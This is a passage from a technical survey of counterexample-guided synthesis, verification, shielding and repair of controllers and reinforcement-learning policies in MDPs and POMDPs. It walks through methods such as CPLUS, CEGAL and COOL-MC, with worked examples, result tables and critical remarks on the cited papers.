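Checking candidates one at a time helps when one choice determines which of the others matter. Suppose the first choice sends the robot to one of 20 rooms, and each room has its own open choice. Under a single candidate, the robot visits only one room, so the counterexample contains two choices. A model of all the candidates includes every room, so evidence from it may involve many more choices.

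*Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (2021) combines the two approaches, using the family model to construct smaller counterexamples more quickly. In the maze, suppose analysis of the family model shows that, under every controller, the robot falls into the pit from the cell of kind C with probability at least 0.45. The robot reaches this cell with probability 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72, so it falls into the pit with probability at least 0.72 · 0.45 = 0.324 whatever it does in C. The counterexample can therefore omit the choice in C, which leaves two choices instead of three, and the program rejects four times as many candidates. PAYNT, a tool that Roman Andriushchenko, Milan Češka and colleagues published in 2021, made this kind of synthesis available to other researchers.

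### Learning a controller with memory

A robot that sees only the kind of cell it is in may need to remember what it has already done. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which models this situation, the controller sees an observation instead of the state and can base each action on the whole history of observations and actions. No algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some controller stays safe with more than a given probability. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement for POMDPs* (2017) applies refinement to these models.

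Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, prove that if any controller exceeds the safety threshold, some controller with finite memory does too. Its memory states are called nodes, and the current node and observation determine the next action and the next node. The number of nodes it needs has no general limit, and a template for every possible size would quickly become too large.

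The CPLUS method learns the controller from a planner called DESPOT. Given a history, DESPOT simulates possible futures and suggests an action, but it cannot guarantee that the action is safe. CPLUS queries DESPOT on a few short histories and records the actions in a table. The table defines a controller in which histories with the same entries share a node. This procedure is a version of Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning automata. Storm then checks whether the controller is safe enough. If not, it lists the controller's most probable failing paths until their total probability is high enough to prove the violation.

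In one example, a robot moves on a small grid, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. It must avoid the bad cells and the edge of the grid with probability above 0.7. The first controller has a single node and always moves right. Four successful moves take the robot off the grid, with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, which exceeds the permitted 0.3. CPLUS queries the planner at each point on this path, and after three moves the planner returns up instead of right. CPLUS then adds the last part of the path to its table, which separates histories that had shared a node. The new controller has four nodes, and it moves right three times and then goes up and down between two safe cells. It stays safe with probability at least 0.9³ = 0.729, and Storm verifies that it meets the bound.

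If the planner is safe enough, it must disagree with the controller somewhere on the listed paths. A path's probability depends only on the system and the actions taken along it, so a planner that took the same actions as the controller on every listed path would also fail with more than the permitted probability. If CPLUS finds no disagreement, the planner is therefore not safe enough and CPLUS reports failure, though another planner might still succeed.

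Any controller that CPLUS returns is safe enough because Storm has checked it. CPLUS is also certain to finish if the planner's behaviour needs only finite memory and exceeds the threshold by some margin, but it is hard to know in advance whether these conditions hold. DESPOT gives later failures less weight, by a factor of 0.95 per step in the experiments. A crash after 50 steps therefore counts 8% as much as an immediate one, so the planner may fail on long tasks. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that longer tasks may be more sensitive to this factor.

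### When the probability equals the bound

The robot must stay safe with probability strictly above a threshold α, so a controller that fails with probability exactly 1 − α violates the requirement. Chakraborty and colleagues define a counterexample as a finite set of failing paths whose total probability exceeds 1 − α, and they state that every violation has one. Their claim is false for this controller, because the total probability of all its failing paths is only 1 − α.

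They describe the check as requiring only a total of at least 1 − α. That would be enough for the argument about the planner, but a finite set may not reach this total either. The three-state chain from the first section violates the requirement for α = 0.5, but its bad paths approach a total of 0.5 without reaching it. A program using exact arithmetic would therefore list those paths forever.

Such a match is not always rare, because the definition allows α = 0, which requires only a nonzero chance of staying safe. A controller violates this requirement only if it fails with probability exactly 1, so every violation is such a match. The robot that always moves right violates it, since it eventually leaves the grid.

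CPLUS could avoid the problem by consulting the planner while Storm is still listing paths. A planner that is safe enough fails with probability below 1 − α, so it must depart from at least one failing path, and the list reaches that path after finitely many steps. But if the planner is not safe enough, the search might never end. The loop of Češka and colleagues avoids this because it uses critical subsystems instead of lists of paths.

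### Results on mazes, hallways and card games

Chakraborty and colleagues compared CPLUS with PAYNT and with Storm's method for POMDPs, which explores the controller's possible beliefs about its position. CPLUS and PAYNT had ten minutes per task. A round is one cycle of building and checking a controller.

| Task | Required probability | CPLUS: nodes, rounds, time | PAYNT: nodes, time | Storm: probability, time |
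|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 0.8 | 14, 1, 8 s | 1, 0.01 s | 0.99, 232 s |
| Small hallway | 0.99 | 25, 3, 78 s | 5, 1.4 s | 1.00, 0.01 s |
| Hallway with 50 steps | 0.99 | 53, 2, 139 s | not found | 1.00, 1 s |
| Missing card, deck of 5 | 0.5 | 118, 2, 45 s | not found | 0.85, 8 s |
| Duplicate card, deck of 4 | 0.5 | 356, 9, 225 s | not found | 0.56, 0.01 s |

PAYNT is far faster when a few nodes are enough, but it fails when the controller needs a long memory. In the long hallway, the robot must move right 50 times before it turns, so it has to count its steps. In the card games, the player has to work out from the cards drawn which card is missing or duplicated. Storm's method does well on both, though its hallway controllers choose actions at random.

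These tasks require a robot to reach a goal, and no finite path shows that it will never get there. CPLUS therefore sets a deadline, 100 steps for the hallways, and treats every run that misses it as a failure. A controller that passes this stricter test also meets the original requirement.

The researchers also generated grids with hidden holes, in which all safe cells look the same. Storm could not guarantee any chance of staying safe on these grids, even after exploring millions of beliefs. CPLUS found a controller in 28 of 40 tests and PAYNT in 39, usually with a single node. In all 28 cases, and on the cheese maze, CPLUS's first controller passed, so it never used a counterexample. Counterexamples helped mainly in the hallways and card games, where CPLUS needed up to nine rounds with DESPOT.

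CPLUS can also use other planners. With the controller Storm had computed as its planner, it solved the long hallway in 23 seconds instead of 139. For the deck of four with a duplicate card, it needed 19 rounds instead of nine but found a controller with 108 nodes instead of 356. With a deck of five, neither CPLUS nor PAYNT found a controller within the time limit, while Storm's method reached a probability of 0.51 in 93 seconds.

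## A policy learned by imitation: counterexamples as negative examples

The synthesis programs in the previous section search a set of possible controllers. A learning program can instead derive a policy that imitates an expert's demonstrations of a task. Like any scheduler, this policy induces a Markov chain, so a model checker can check it against the probability bound. If it violates the bound, the earlier methods can produce a counterexample. Zhou and Li (*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, 2017) fed such counterexamples back to the learning program as negative examples, which show behavior to avoid.

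### Safe demonstrations, unsafe imitation

In the first example, an agent on an 8 by 8 grid has to get from the upper-left corner to the lower-right one. In each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring cell, but with probability 0.2 it moves at random instead. Some cells are unsafe, and the requirement limits the probability of entering one within 64 steps.

The expert follows the best policy for a reward that is high near the goal and low near the unsafe cells. This policy still enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 24.6%. Zhou and Li gave a standard imitation algorithm 10,000 of the expert's runs, all of which reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. The resulting policy enters an unsafe cell with probability 82.6%.

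The 10,000 runs must have been selected to exclude unsafe ones. With a 24.6% risk per run, about 2,460 of 10,000 unselected runs would have been unsafe, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 10¹²²⁶. Such selection is realistic, because human experts tend to demonstrate successes and a failure may wreck the equipment. But it deprives the learning program of the runs that would have shown where the danger is.

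### What the imitator tries to match

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's algorithm, which Zhou and Li build on, assumes that the expert is maximising a reward that is a weighted sum of each state's features, with unknown weights. The features are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe the state. On the grid, each state has four features, which depend on its distances to the two best and the two worst cells.

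A policy's expected features are the average totals of each feature over a run, with each step counting 0.99 times as much as the one before. Its expected reward is the weighted sum of these features. A policy whose expected features are close to the expert's therefore earns nearly the same reward as the expert, whatever the true weights are. The algorithm repeatedly looks for the weights under which the expert outperforms all the policies found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to them. It stops when the margin falls below a tolerance.

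Zhou and Li set this tolerance to 10, which may explain the unsafe imitation. Crossing three unsafe cells instead of three safe ones changes each of the four totals by at most 3, so the distance between the two lists of totals is at most 6. Waiting at the goal for the rest of the run can add tens of units. A policy that crosses the unsafe area can therefore count as a good match. Zhou and Li found that the learned reward was high at the goal but differed little between unsafe cells and their neighbours.

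### Adding the failures

Their algorithm, CEGAL (counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning), starts with a policy that meets the safety requirement, however badly it performs the task. On the grid, staying in the first cell is enough. It also starts with the ordinary imitated policy, and then repeats these steps:

1. The model checker PRISM checks the latest policy. If the policy is safe and within the tolerance of the expert, the algorithm returns it. If it is safe but further away, the algorithm adds it to a set of safe policies.
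2. If the policy is unsafe, the tool COMICS lists its most probable bad paths until they exceed the bound, as for the leader-election ring. The algorithm computes the expected features of this path set and stores them.
3. The algorithm chooses new weights and computes the best policy for them.

The new weights have to serve two aims. The expert should score higher than the safe policies found so far, which moves the next policy towards the expert, and the safe policies should score higher than the counterexamples, which moves it away from the failures. A number k between 0 and 1 sets the balance. The algorithm maximises the smallest value of

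weights · (k · (expert − safe policy) + (1 − k) · (safe policy − counterexample))

over all the stored safe policies and counterexamples, where each name stands for a list of expected features. The weights, taken together as a vector, may have length at most 1. If k is 1, this is ordinary imitation.

Suppose there are two features, time near the goal and time near a pit. The expert has 60 and 0, the only safe policy stays at the start and has 0 and 0, and the counterexample has 0 and 5. The best weights are then:

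| k | Weight of the goal | Weight of the pit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | −0.24 |
| 0.125 | 0.86 | −0.50 |

The algorithm begins with k = 1 and a floor of 0. After each unsafe policy, it moves k halfway towards the floor, which gives safety more weight, until a policy is safe. It then raises the floor to the current k and resets k to 1. If the policy for k = 0.25 is the first safe one, the floor becomes 0.25, and later failures lower k from 1 to 0.625, then to 0.4375. When k comes within 0.00001 of the floor and the policy is still unsafe, the algorithm returns the safe policy closest to the expert.

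### What the guarantee covers

Zhou and Li prove that the resulting policy meets the safety requirement and is at least as close to the expert as the starting policy. The proof assumes a safe starting policy, which a model checker can compute if the requirement is satisfiable and the MDP's transition probabilities are known.

The safety half of the guarantee comes from the model checker, because the algorithm only returns policies that have passed the check. This half would hold even if the counterexamples were useless. The other half is weak, because the starting policy may just stand still, and in the worst case the algorithm returns that policy.

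Safety also influences the policy only through the weights, so the method cannot find a safe policy, however well it performs, unless that policy is optimal for some choice of weights. With four features on a grid of 64 cells, this could exclude many good policies.

The algorithm always terminates, but with these settings the proof guarantees only that the floor rises at most 200,000 times. In the experiments, Zhou and Li stopped after 50 iterations.

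### Results on three tasks

On the grid, CEGAL returned a policy with a 19.0% risk when the limit was 20%, and one with a 4.2% risk when the limit was 5%. Both policies are safer than the expert. With the 20% limit, the learned reward distinguished the unsafe cells from the others.

The second task is to balance a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps by pushing the cart left or right. A state is unsafe if the pole leans more than 20 degrees to one side while the cart is more than 0.3 units from the centre on the same side. The third task is to drive an underpowered car up a hill within 66 steps. The car has to gather momentum by rolling back and forth in a valley and must not exceed a speed limit near either hilltop. The learning program received 2,000 safe demonstrations of each.

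| Limit on the risk | Cart and pole: risk | Steps balanced | Car: risk | Steps to the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| 60% | – | – | 43.4% | 57 |
| 50% | – | – | 47.2% | 55 |
| 40% | – | – | 29.3% | 61 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
| 25% | 9.3% | 136 | – | – |
| 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | fails |
| 15% | 6.9% | 118 | – | – |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 | – | – |
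| 5% | 0.04% | 83 | – | – |
| Safest policy | 0% | 8 | 0% | fails |

Every CEGAL policy stays within its limit. Moderate limits reduce performance only slightly compared with ordinary imitation, but strict limits reduce it a lot. With a 5% limit, the pole stays up half as long as with ordinary imitation, and with a 20% limit, the car never reaches the top in time. The safest policies let the pole fall near the centre or leave the car at the bottom of the valley.

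Some of this loss is avoidable. On the cart, the policy for the 10% limit is safer and steadier than the one for the 30% limit, although the 30% limit also allows it. CEGAL therefore does not find the best policy that a limit permits. The car's expert also reached the top in 40 steps on average and never broke the speed limit in its demonstrations. If those 2,000 demonstrations were not selected from a larger set, the expert's risk is very likely below 0.2%, so a fast and safe policy exists that CEGAL did not find.

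The experiments compare CEGAL with ordinary imitation and with the safest policy. They do not include a version that lowers k after each failure but ignores the counterexample, or one that uses the failed policy's own expected features instead, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the counterexamples.

Generating the counterexamples took little time. On a 64 by 64 grid with 4,096 states, an iteration took about 57 seconds, including 1.6 seconds to generate the counterexample and 23 for model checking.

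### Safe in which model?

The grid problem specifies its transition probabilities. For the cart and the car, the learning program has no access to the true dynamics, so Zhou and Li built each MDP from sampled data. The risks in the table are probabilities in these models, and the guarantee holds only there. The numbers of steps come from 5,000 runs in the actual simulator. Zhou and Li do not report a count of unsafe states in those runs, which would have shown whether the limits also held outside the model.

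### What a single vector leaves out

CEGAL reduces a counterexample to one list of feature averages, which loses detail. Suppose a path crosses three corridor cells and then enters a pit because the policy turned the wrong way in the last one. Ignoring the discount, its totals are 3 for "corridor" and 1 for "pit". If the safe policies visit neither, moving away from this path lowers the corridor's weight three times as much as the pit's, even if the corridor is the only way to the exit. The expert's demonstrations, which also use the corridor, may correct this, but the wrong turn is still not recorded because the features describe only states, not actions.

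Averaging over many paths removes more information. If half of the bad paths pass a cliff on the left and half pass a swamp on the right, the average describes an agent that spends some time near each. The averages also leave out most of the bad behaviour when the risk is far above the limit. For the policy with a risk of 82.6% and a limit of 20%, listing stops soon after the paths' total probability passes 20%, so the averages cover only about a quarter of the bad behaviour. Bad paths also end at the first unsafe state, while a policy's features keep accumulating, so part of the distance between their feature averages reflects only path length. Zhou and Li do not say whether they correct for this.

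CPLUS, the method for robots with limited sight, avoids this loss by querying a planner along each failing path. But it needs a planner that can answer in any situation, whereas CEGAL needs only recorded demonstrations.

*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhao, 2022) extends CEGAL to several agents that act in the same environment and tests the extension with two agents on a grid.

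### Checking neural policies state by state

Many learned policies are now neural networks. COOL-MC, a tool by Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), connects them to the model checker Storm. It starts in the initial state, runs the network to get an action, adds the states to which this action can lead, and repeats this for each new state. This builds the induced chain without the parts of the MDP that the policy never visits. COOL-MC uses the network only as a function from states to actions, so the network's size hardly matters. The tool handles networks that always choose the same action in a state, and *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the approach to networks that choose actions probabilistically.

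Three case studies from 2026 show the size of the models. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) covers the treatment of sepsis in intensive care. The other two, both titled *COOL-MC* (2026), cover ordering platelets for a blood bank and maintaining three bridges for 20 years.

| Task | Full MDP: states, transitions | Induced chain: states, transitions | Learned policy | Best possible |
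|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 717; 112,821 | 717; 35,045 | 87.5% survive | 87.5% |
| Platelets | 1,684,220; 20.4 million | 5,209; 41,987 | 2.9% risk of running out within 200 steps | about 3 · 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Bridges | 156,579; 50.9 million | 27,856; 227,468 | 3.55% risk that a bridge fails | 0 |

The sepsis policy was also learned by imitation. The network first learned to copy an optimal policy that Storm had computed, then trained further under a safety mechanism that replaced any suboptimal action. It had an example for every state, including those that a successful run rarely visits, so it avoided the gap in Zhou and Li's demonstrations. But it based its decisions mainly on the previous dose of fluids, which was the most important input in 93.4% of the states, so it may fail on patients outside the model. The model comes from about 17,000 patient records and groups patients into 716 conditions,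 so the 87.5% is again a probability in an estimated model.

Storm could also solve the full MDP in all three cases, and its policies were at least as good as the learned ones. The learned platelet policy is about 90 million times more likely to run out of platelets than Storm's. Checking the induced chain is necessary only when the full MDP is too large to solve, and the platelet model gives an indication of how much larger a model this method can handle.

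These studies diagnose the policies by changing them and checking again, without path sets or critical subsystems. When the bridge network received false dates that always fell in the last four years of the plan, the risk of a failure rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. This suggests the policy neglects maintenance towards the end, when the consequences would fall outside the plan. In the platelet study, replacing every order of 14 units with one of 6 affected 11.8% of the states but left the risk almost the same. Such tests need a hypothesis about what might be wrong, whereas a counterexample can point to a fault nobody suspected.

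The approach requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory. Gross notes that a modeller can add the relevant history to the state, but this makes the model larger. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) covers recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step. It samples the memory contents that can occur and estimates the probability of bad behaviour, with statistical error bounds. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) covers networks that generate a sequence step by step. It builds a Markov chain from the network's probabilities, leaves out the unlikely branches, and bounds the resulting error.

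### Accuracy is a poor guide to safety

Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of small policy networks directly, without training, and use feedback to repair them. His largest model has 16,496 states. In one task, a taxi has to complete two jobs and must never carry a passenger when it has fewer than four units of fuel.

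In one run, the first network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then used a list of states where the network deviated from the optimal actions to edit the weights. The share of optimal actions rose to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. Most states lie off the taxi's route, where mistakes do no harm, but a single mistake on the route can make the taxi fail every time.

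A single round of feedback from the model checker restored the probability to 1. The feedback included the computed probability, up to 200 states with the chosen actions, and one simulated run, but did not mark the states that caused the failure. The simulated run was probably enough here, because a policy that always fails will also fail in simulation. With the bridge policy, about 96 of 100 simulated runs would show nothing wrong, so a path set or critical subsystem would be more useful.

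The same distinction limits a proposal by Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues in *Counterexample-Guided Policy Improvement for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*. They learn a decision tree from optimal policies for small versions of a system and apply it to much larger ones. If the tree fails there, they would add data from the failed runs and retrain it. They restrict this to requirements that must hold with probability 1, where one run can show a violation.

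### Path sets for neural policies

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) uses path sets for neural policies whose systems are too large to explore state by state. It applies the abstraction refinement method of Hermanns and colleagues to these policies. In its coarse model, a step between two groups of states exists only if the policy would take it from at least one real state in the first group.

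If the coarse model breaks the bound, the program tests whether the model's most probable bad paths are real. A path can be spurious even if the system allows it, because the network may choose a different action in the states that the path really passes through. In that case, the program adds a condition that approximates the boundary between the states where the network picks one action and those where it picks the other.

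Each of these tests encodes the network in a logical formula, with one non-linear constraint per neuron, so network size matters a great deal here. The exact test checks whether enough of the paths are real from the same initial state, which is too hard for most solvers. Vinzent and colleagues replace it with a simpler test that can miss real violations but never reports a false one. Running the program with different bounds also gives lower and upper limits on the true risk.

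On probabilistic versions of earlier benchmarks, the program found useful limits, while existing probabilistic model checkers solved almost none of the problems. The researchers translated the network into the model checkers' input languages for this comparison. COOL-MC avoids this translation by querying the network, but it has to visit every state the policy can reach.

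## Agents that learn by exploring: training inside critical subsystems

The imitation method CEGAL needs an MDP and an expert's demonstrations, but an agent that learns by trial and error may have neither. It discovers that a state is unsafe only by entering it, so it fails in the real environment during training. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) uses counterexamples to reduce the number of these failures. The agent builds a rough model from its own experience. Whenever it fails too often, a program extracts small critical subsystems from this model and trains the agent on them before it explores further.

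### Exploring until failures are too frequent

The agent uses Q-learning, which stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The value estimates the total reward that will follow. After each step, the agent receives a reward r, arrives in a state s′ and updates

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · highest Q in s′)

where α sets how fast it learns and γ discounts later rewards. It usually picks the action with the highest value and sometimes a random one. If the states are continuous, a neural network replaces the table of values.

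Each attempt at the task is an episode, which ends if the agent enters an unsafe state. The probability of entering one must be at most λ. After each episode, a statistical test updates a probability distribution over the agent's true failure rate. Exploration stops once at least 50 episodes have run and the odds that this rate exceeds λ are above a threshold, which Ji and Filieri set to 1. If λ is 0.2 and the test starts from a uniform distribution, ten failures in 50 episodes are enough to stop exploration, but nine are not.

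### A model made of boxes

The program then uses as few boxes as possible to cover all the unsafe states that the agent has visited, where a box is a range of values for each coordinate. Some safe states may fall inside these boxes, up to a share of 5% or 15%. The edges of the boxes also divide up the safe region, and the program merges neighbouring parts that behave almost alike. This reduces a grid with 3,200 states to 30. The transition probabilities between the parts are the frequencies of those transitions in the recorded episodes.

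The resulting abstract MDP contains only the dangers the agent has already met, because unvisited regions count as safe. The program searches this MDP for a small critical subsystem, using the mixed-integer linear program for smallest command sets with transitions as the commands.

The requirement covers every policy, so a counterexample exists if any policy in the model breaks the limit, even when the agent itself behaves well. To keep the evidence relevant, Ji and Filieri lower the penalty for including a transition if the agent assigns its action a high value. This steers the solver towards unsafe behaviour that the agent is likely to choose. To obtain further counterexamples, the program excludes some of the transitions it has already used and solves the problem again. On average, it generated 6 to 21 counterexamples per interruption, depending on the task.

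### Replaying the dangerous part

A simulated run starts in the initial state and takes the action that the counterexample prescribes. The program draws the next box at random, using the estimated probabilities, and then picks a recorded step from the current box to that one. If the run reaches an unsafe state, the agent receives a penalty.

Suppose an action with value 0.5 leads into a hole, the learning rate α is 0.1 and the penalty is −1. The update lowers the value to 0.9 · 0.5 − 0.1 · 1 = 0.35. The update uses the highest value in the next state, so earlier actions lose value only if that highest value falls. If a dangerous place has a good way out, the agent therefore learns to take it and need not avoid the place altogether.

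These simulations can exaggerate the danger. Ji and Filieri state that every simulated run eventually reaches an unsafe state with probability 1, although a critical subsystem only has to reach one with probability above λ. In general, this is possible only if the simulation leaves out the steps by which the agent would escape. An action that leads into a hole one time in ten would then bring a penalty every time. Later exploration can correct the action's learned value, because the training never forbids an action.

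Ji and Filieri argue that if some policy with the highest possible reward also meets the limit, learning converges to such a policy. If no such policy exists, the agent may learn one that breaks the limit. The method can therefore choose a safe policy among equally rewarding ones, but in the long run it does not give up reward for safety.

### What the safety rates measure

Ji and Filieri tested the method on four tasks and averaged ten runs for each:

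- On the frozen lake, an 8 by 8 grid, the agent slips sideways in two moves out of three and must avoid holes.
- On the two larger grids, the agent must visit two goals in order, and 15% of its moves go in a random direction. One grid has discrete positions and the other continuous ones.
- The Mars rover has to reach a target in a real Martian landscape, whose unsafe regions do not fit exactly into boxes.

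The comparison is with ordinary Q-learning, or with its neural version on the two continuous tasks.

| Task | λ | Safety rate implied by λ | Rate without counterexamples | Rate with counterexamples | Reward without, with | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.339 | 0.443 | 0.55, 0.59 | 0.71 s |
| Discrete grid | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.92, 0.99 | 0.08 s |
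| Continuous grid | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.548 | 0.687 | 0.75, 0.78 | 2.31 s |
| Mars rover | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.681 | 0.775 | 0.95, 0.86 | 3.87 s |

The safety rate rose on every task, and reward fell only on the Mars rover task. Ji and Filieri report an average improvement of 40.3%, which is the mean of the relative gains in safety rate of 31%, 91%, 25% and 14%. Without the 91% gain on the discrete grid, the average would be 23%. In absolute terms, the rates rose by 15 percentage points on average. Ji and Filieri also describe the 40.3% in the abstract as a reduction in safety violations, but the share of unsafe episodes fell by 29% on average.

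All four rates remain below the values that the limits imply, but the final policies may still meet their limits, because the column probably does not describe them. Ji and Filieri do not define its heading, "safe.prob", but their plots show accumulated safety rates, which count all the episodes so far. The appendix gives average accumulated rates of about 37% to 46% for the frozen lake under various settings, in line with the 0.443 in the table. An agent that fails in each of its first 400 episodes and in 10% of the next 600 has an accumulated rate of 54%, although its current policy fails half as often as a limit of 0.2 allows. Accumulated rates would explain why Ji and Filieri describe the discrete grid as passing its target while the table gives 0.572.

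The column is thus a reasonable measure of how many times the agent failed while learning, which the method is meant to reduce. But Ji and Filieri report no separate check of the finished policies, so the results don't show whether those policies meet the requirement.

The experiments also don't show how much the critical subsystems contribute. Every simulated step comes from the agent's own records, and a simpler program could replay recorded failures with a penalty. The only other comparison is with a method that changes the rewards to discourage unsafe behaviour. That method reached 0.401 on the frozen lake and 0.387 on the discrete grid, and Ji and Filieri did not apply it to the continuous tasks. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Formal Verification* instead uses the verification tool as an expert that corrects the network whenever the policy fails. This cut the number of training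 episodes by up to 70% on a frozen lake and the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Repairing a finished policy

Other methods start with a trained policy known to be unsafe. In Boetius and Leue (2024), *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, the environment is deterministic, so a counterexample is an initial state from which the policy reaches an unsafe state, rather than a set of paths.

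A repair has to change the policy until its runs from all known counterexamples are safe. Simulating these runs after every small change is expensive, and the gradients can grow out of control because each run applies the policy many times in a row. Boetius and Leue therefore train a second network, called a safety critic, to predict the worst moment of a run. For example, if safety means keeping a positive distance from the car in front and the distances on a run are 12, 5 and −1 metres, the correct prediction is −1. The method then alternates between two steps:

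1. It retrains the critic until the critic predicts a negative number for every known counterexample that is still unsafe.
2. It changes the policy to earn as much reward as possible while the critic predicts at least 0 for all these states.

A verifier then looks for new counterexamples, and the process repeats. If it stops, the policy is safe from every initial state, but it may never stop. Boetius and Leue describe a loop in which the critic forgets why the original policy was unsafe and the policy returns to its original behaviour. They suggest keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data to prevent this. They left experiments to future work. To handle probability bounds, the critic would have to predict a probability instead of the outcome of one run.

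*ARES* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. It first repairs the reward model, which scores the language model's answers during training, because a faulty reward model would continue to reward unsafe answers.

### Searching for failures and correcting them locally

*Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) searches for a policy's failures by varying conditions such as a pole's length or a lander's initial speed. A statistical model predicts which conditions bring the policy closest to a violation, and the program tests those next. When it finds a failure, it excludes that failure from the rest of the search. The method does not verify the policy or build a model of its environment.

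A second policy then learns to act safely from the states just before each failure. The program uses it to adjust the original policy in those states only, in small steps. For comparison, the researchers also trained new policies from scratch. The table gives the number of failures in each search, which tested up to 200 conditions:

| Task | Original policy | New policy, penalty for violations | New policy, failures only | New policy, original data and failures | Corrected policy |
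|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 174 | 179 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Pendulum | 80 | 89 | 102 | 0 | 89 |
| Two-legged walker | 41 | 45 | 145 | 41 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 41 | 42 | 18 | 5 | 0 |

The text reports no failures for any corrected policy, so the 89 for the pendulum may be a misprint. Correcting the policies took a quarter to half as many training steps as retraining them from scratch with both kinds of data.

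After training on failures alone, the walker failed more than three times as often as before. The researchers explain that a policy trained this way loses the good behaviour of the original.

These counts are not failure probabilities, because the search is designed to pick difficult conditions. For the same reason, a search that finds no failures does not show that the risk is below any particular number. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta acknowledge that their method provides no formal guarantee.

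### Shields that enforce a probability bound

An engineer can add a shield instead of repairing the policy. A shield is a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces actions that are too dangerous. If the requirement is that nothing bad ever happens, a shield can block exactly those actions that could lead to a bad state later. This makes every policy safe and never interferes with a policy that is already safe.

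Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that, for a probability bound between 0 and 1, no shield can do both in every MDP. Their proof uses a five-state model that can be pictured as two rooms. The agent enters the left or the right room with probability 0.5 each. Each room has a safe door and a door to the bad state, and the bound is 0.5.

An agent that uses the bad door in only one room, left or right, is within the bound, but an agent that uses it in both rooms fails with probability 1. The shield observes only the room that the agent has entered. If it allows both bad doors, the agent that uses both breaks the bound, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with a safe agent. A program that observes one run therefore cannot perfectly enforce a bound on the combined probability of many runs, for the same reason that one run cannot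 refute such a bound.

Some earlier shields allow any action that raises the risk only slightly, but these increases can add up. Ten steps that each add a risk of 0.05 give a total risk of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40.

Heck and colleagues propose shields that always keep the risk within the bound. The simplest assumes that the agent behaves as badly as possible in every situation except its current one, so in the example it blocks both bad doors. A less restrictive shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then considers the agent's attempted choices one at a time. It permits a choice if even the worst policy it would then allow stays within the bound. In the example, it permits the first bad door the agent tries and keeps the other blocked.

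The shield can learn these choices while the agent is running, but it must wait until an episode ends before it permits a new choice. Otherwise, every run could get permission for the bad door in its own room, and the total risk would again be 1.

The experiments included agents that pursued their reward without regard to safety. With a bound of 0.2, the results were as follows, where each entry gives the risk and the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed:

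| Task | Risk without a shield | Only the safest actions | Tolerates small increases | Learns between episodes | Built from recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.062; 87% | 0.097; 91% |
| Drone delivery | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% |
| Drone delivery, larger map | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% |

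The tolerant shield did best on the larger map, but it had no effect on the other two tasks, where it left the risk above the bound. The new shields kept the risk within the bound in every case, and the shield that learns between episodes still handled at least 700 decisions per second.

This guarantee requires the complete MDP, which Ji and Filieri's agents do not have. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* likewise guarantees safety during training only if the safety-relevant dynamics are known. One could build a shield from the abstract model of boxes, but it would guarantee the bound only in that estimated model and would not protect the agent from dangers it has not yet discovered.

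A shield also does not fix the faulty policy. In the smaller drone task, the shield that learns between episodes replaced almost half of the agent's actions. An engineer would probably want to retrain such an agent and keep the shield as a safeguard.

### Does a repair remove the fault or move it?

Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, measured both the failures a repair fixes and the new ones it causes. Their driving policy collided or left the road in 244 of 1,708 simulated scenarios. Ordinary reinforcement learning on unsafe scenarios repaired 111 of the 244 but made 593 of the 1,464 safe scenarios unsafe, raising the total number of unsafe scenarios to 726. A test on the original failures alone would have shown an improvement, even though the number of unsafe scenarios had nearly tripled.

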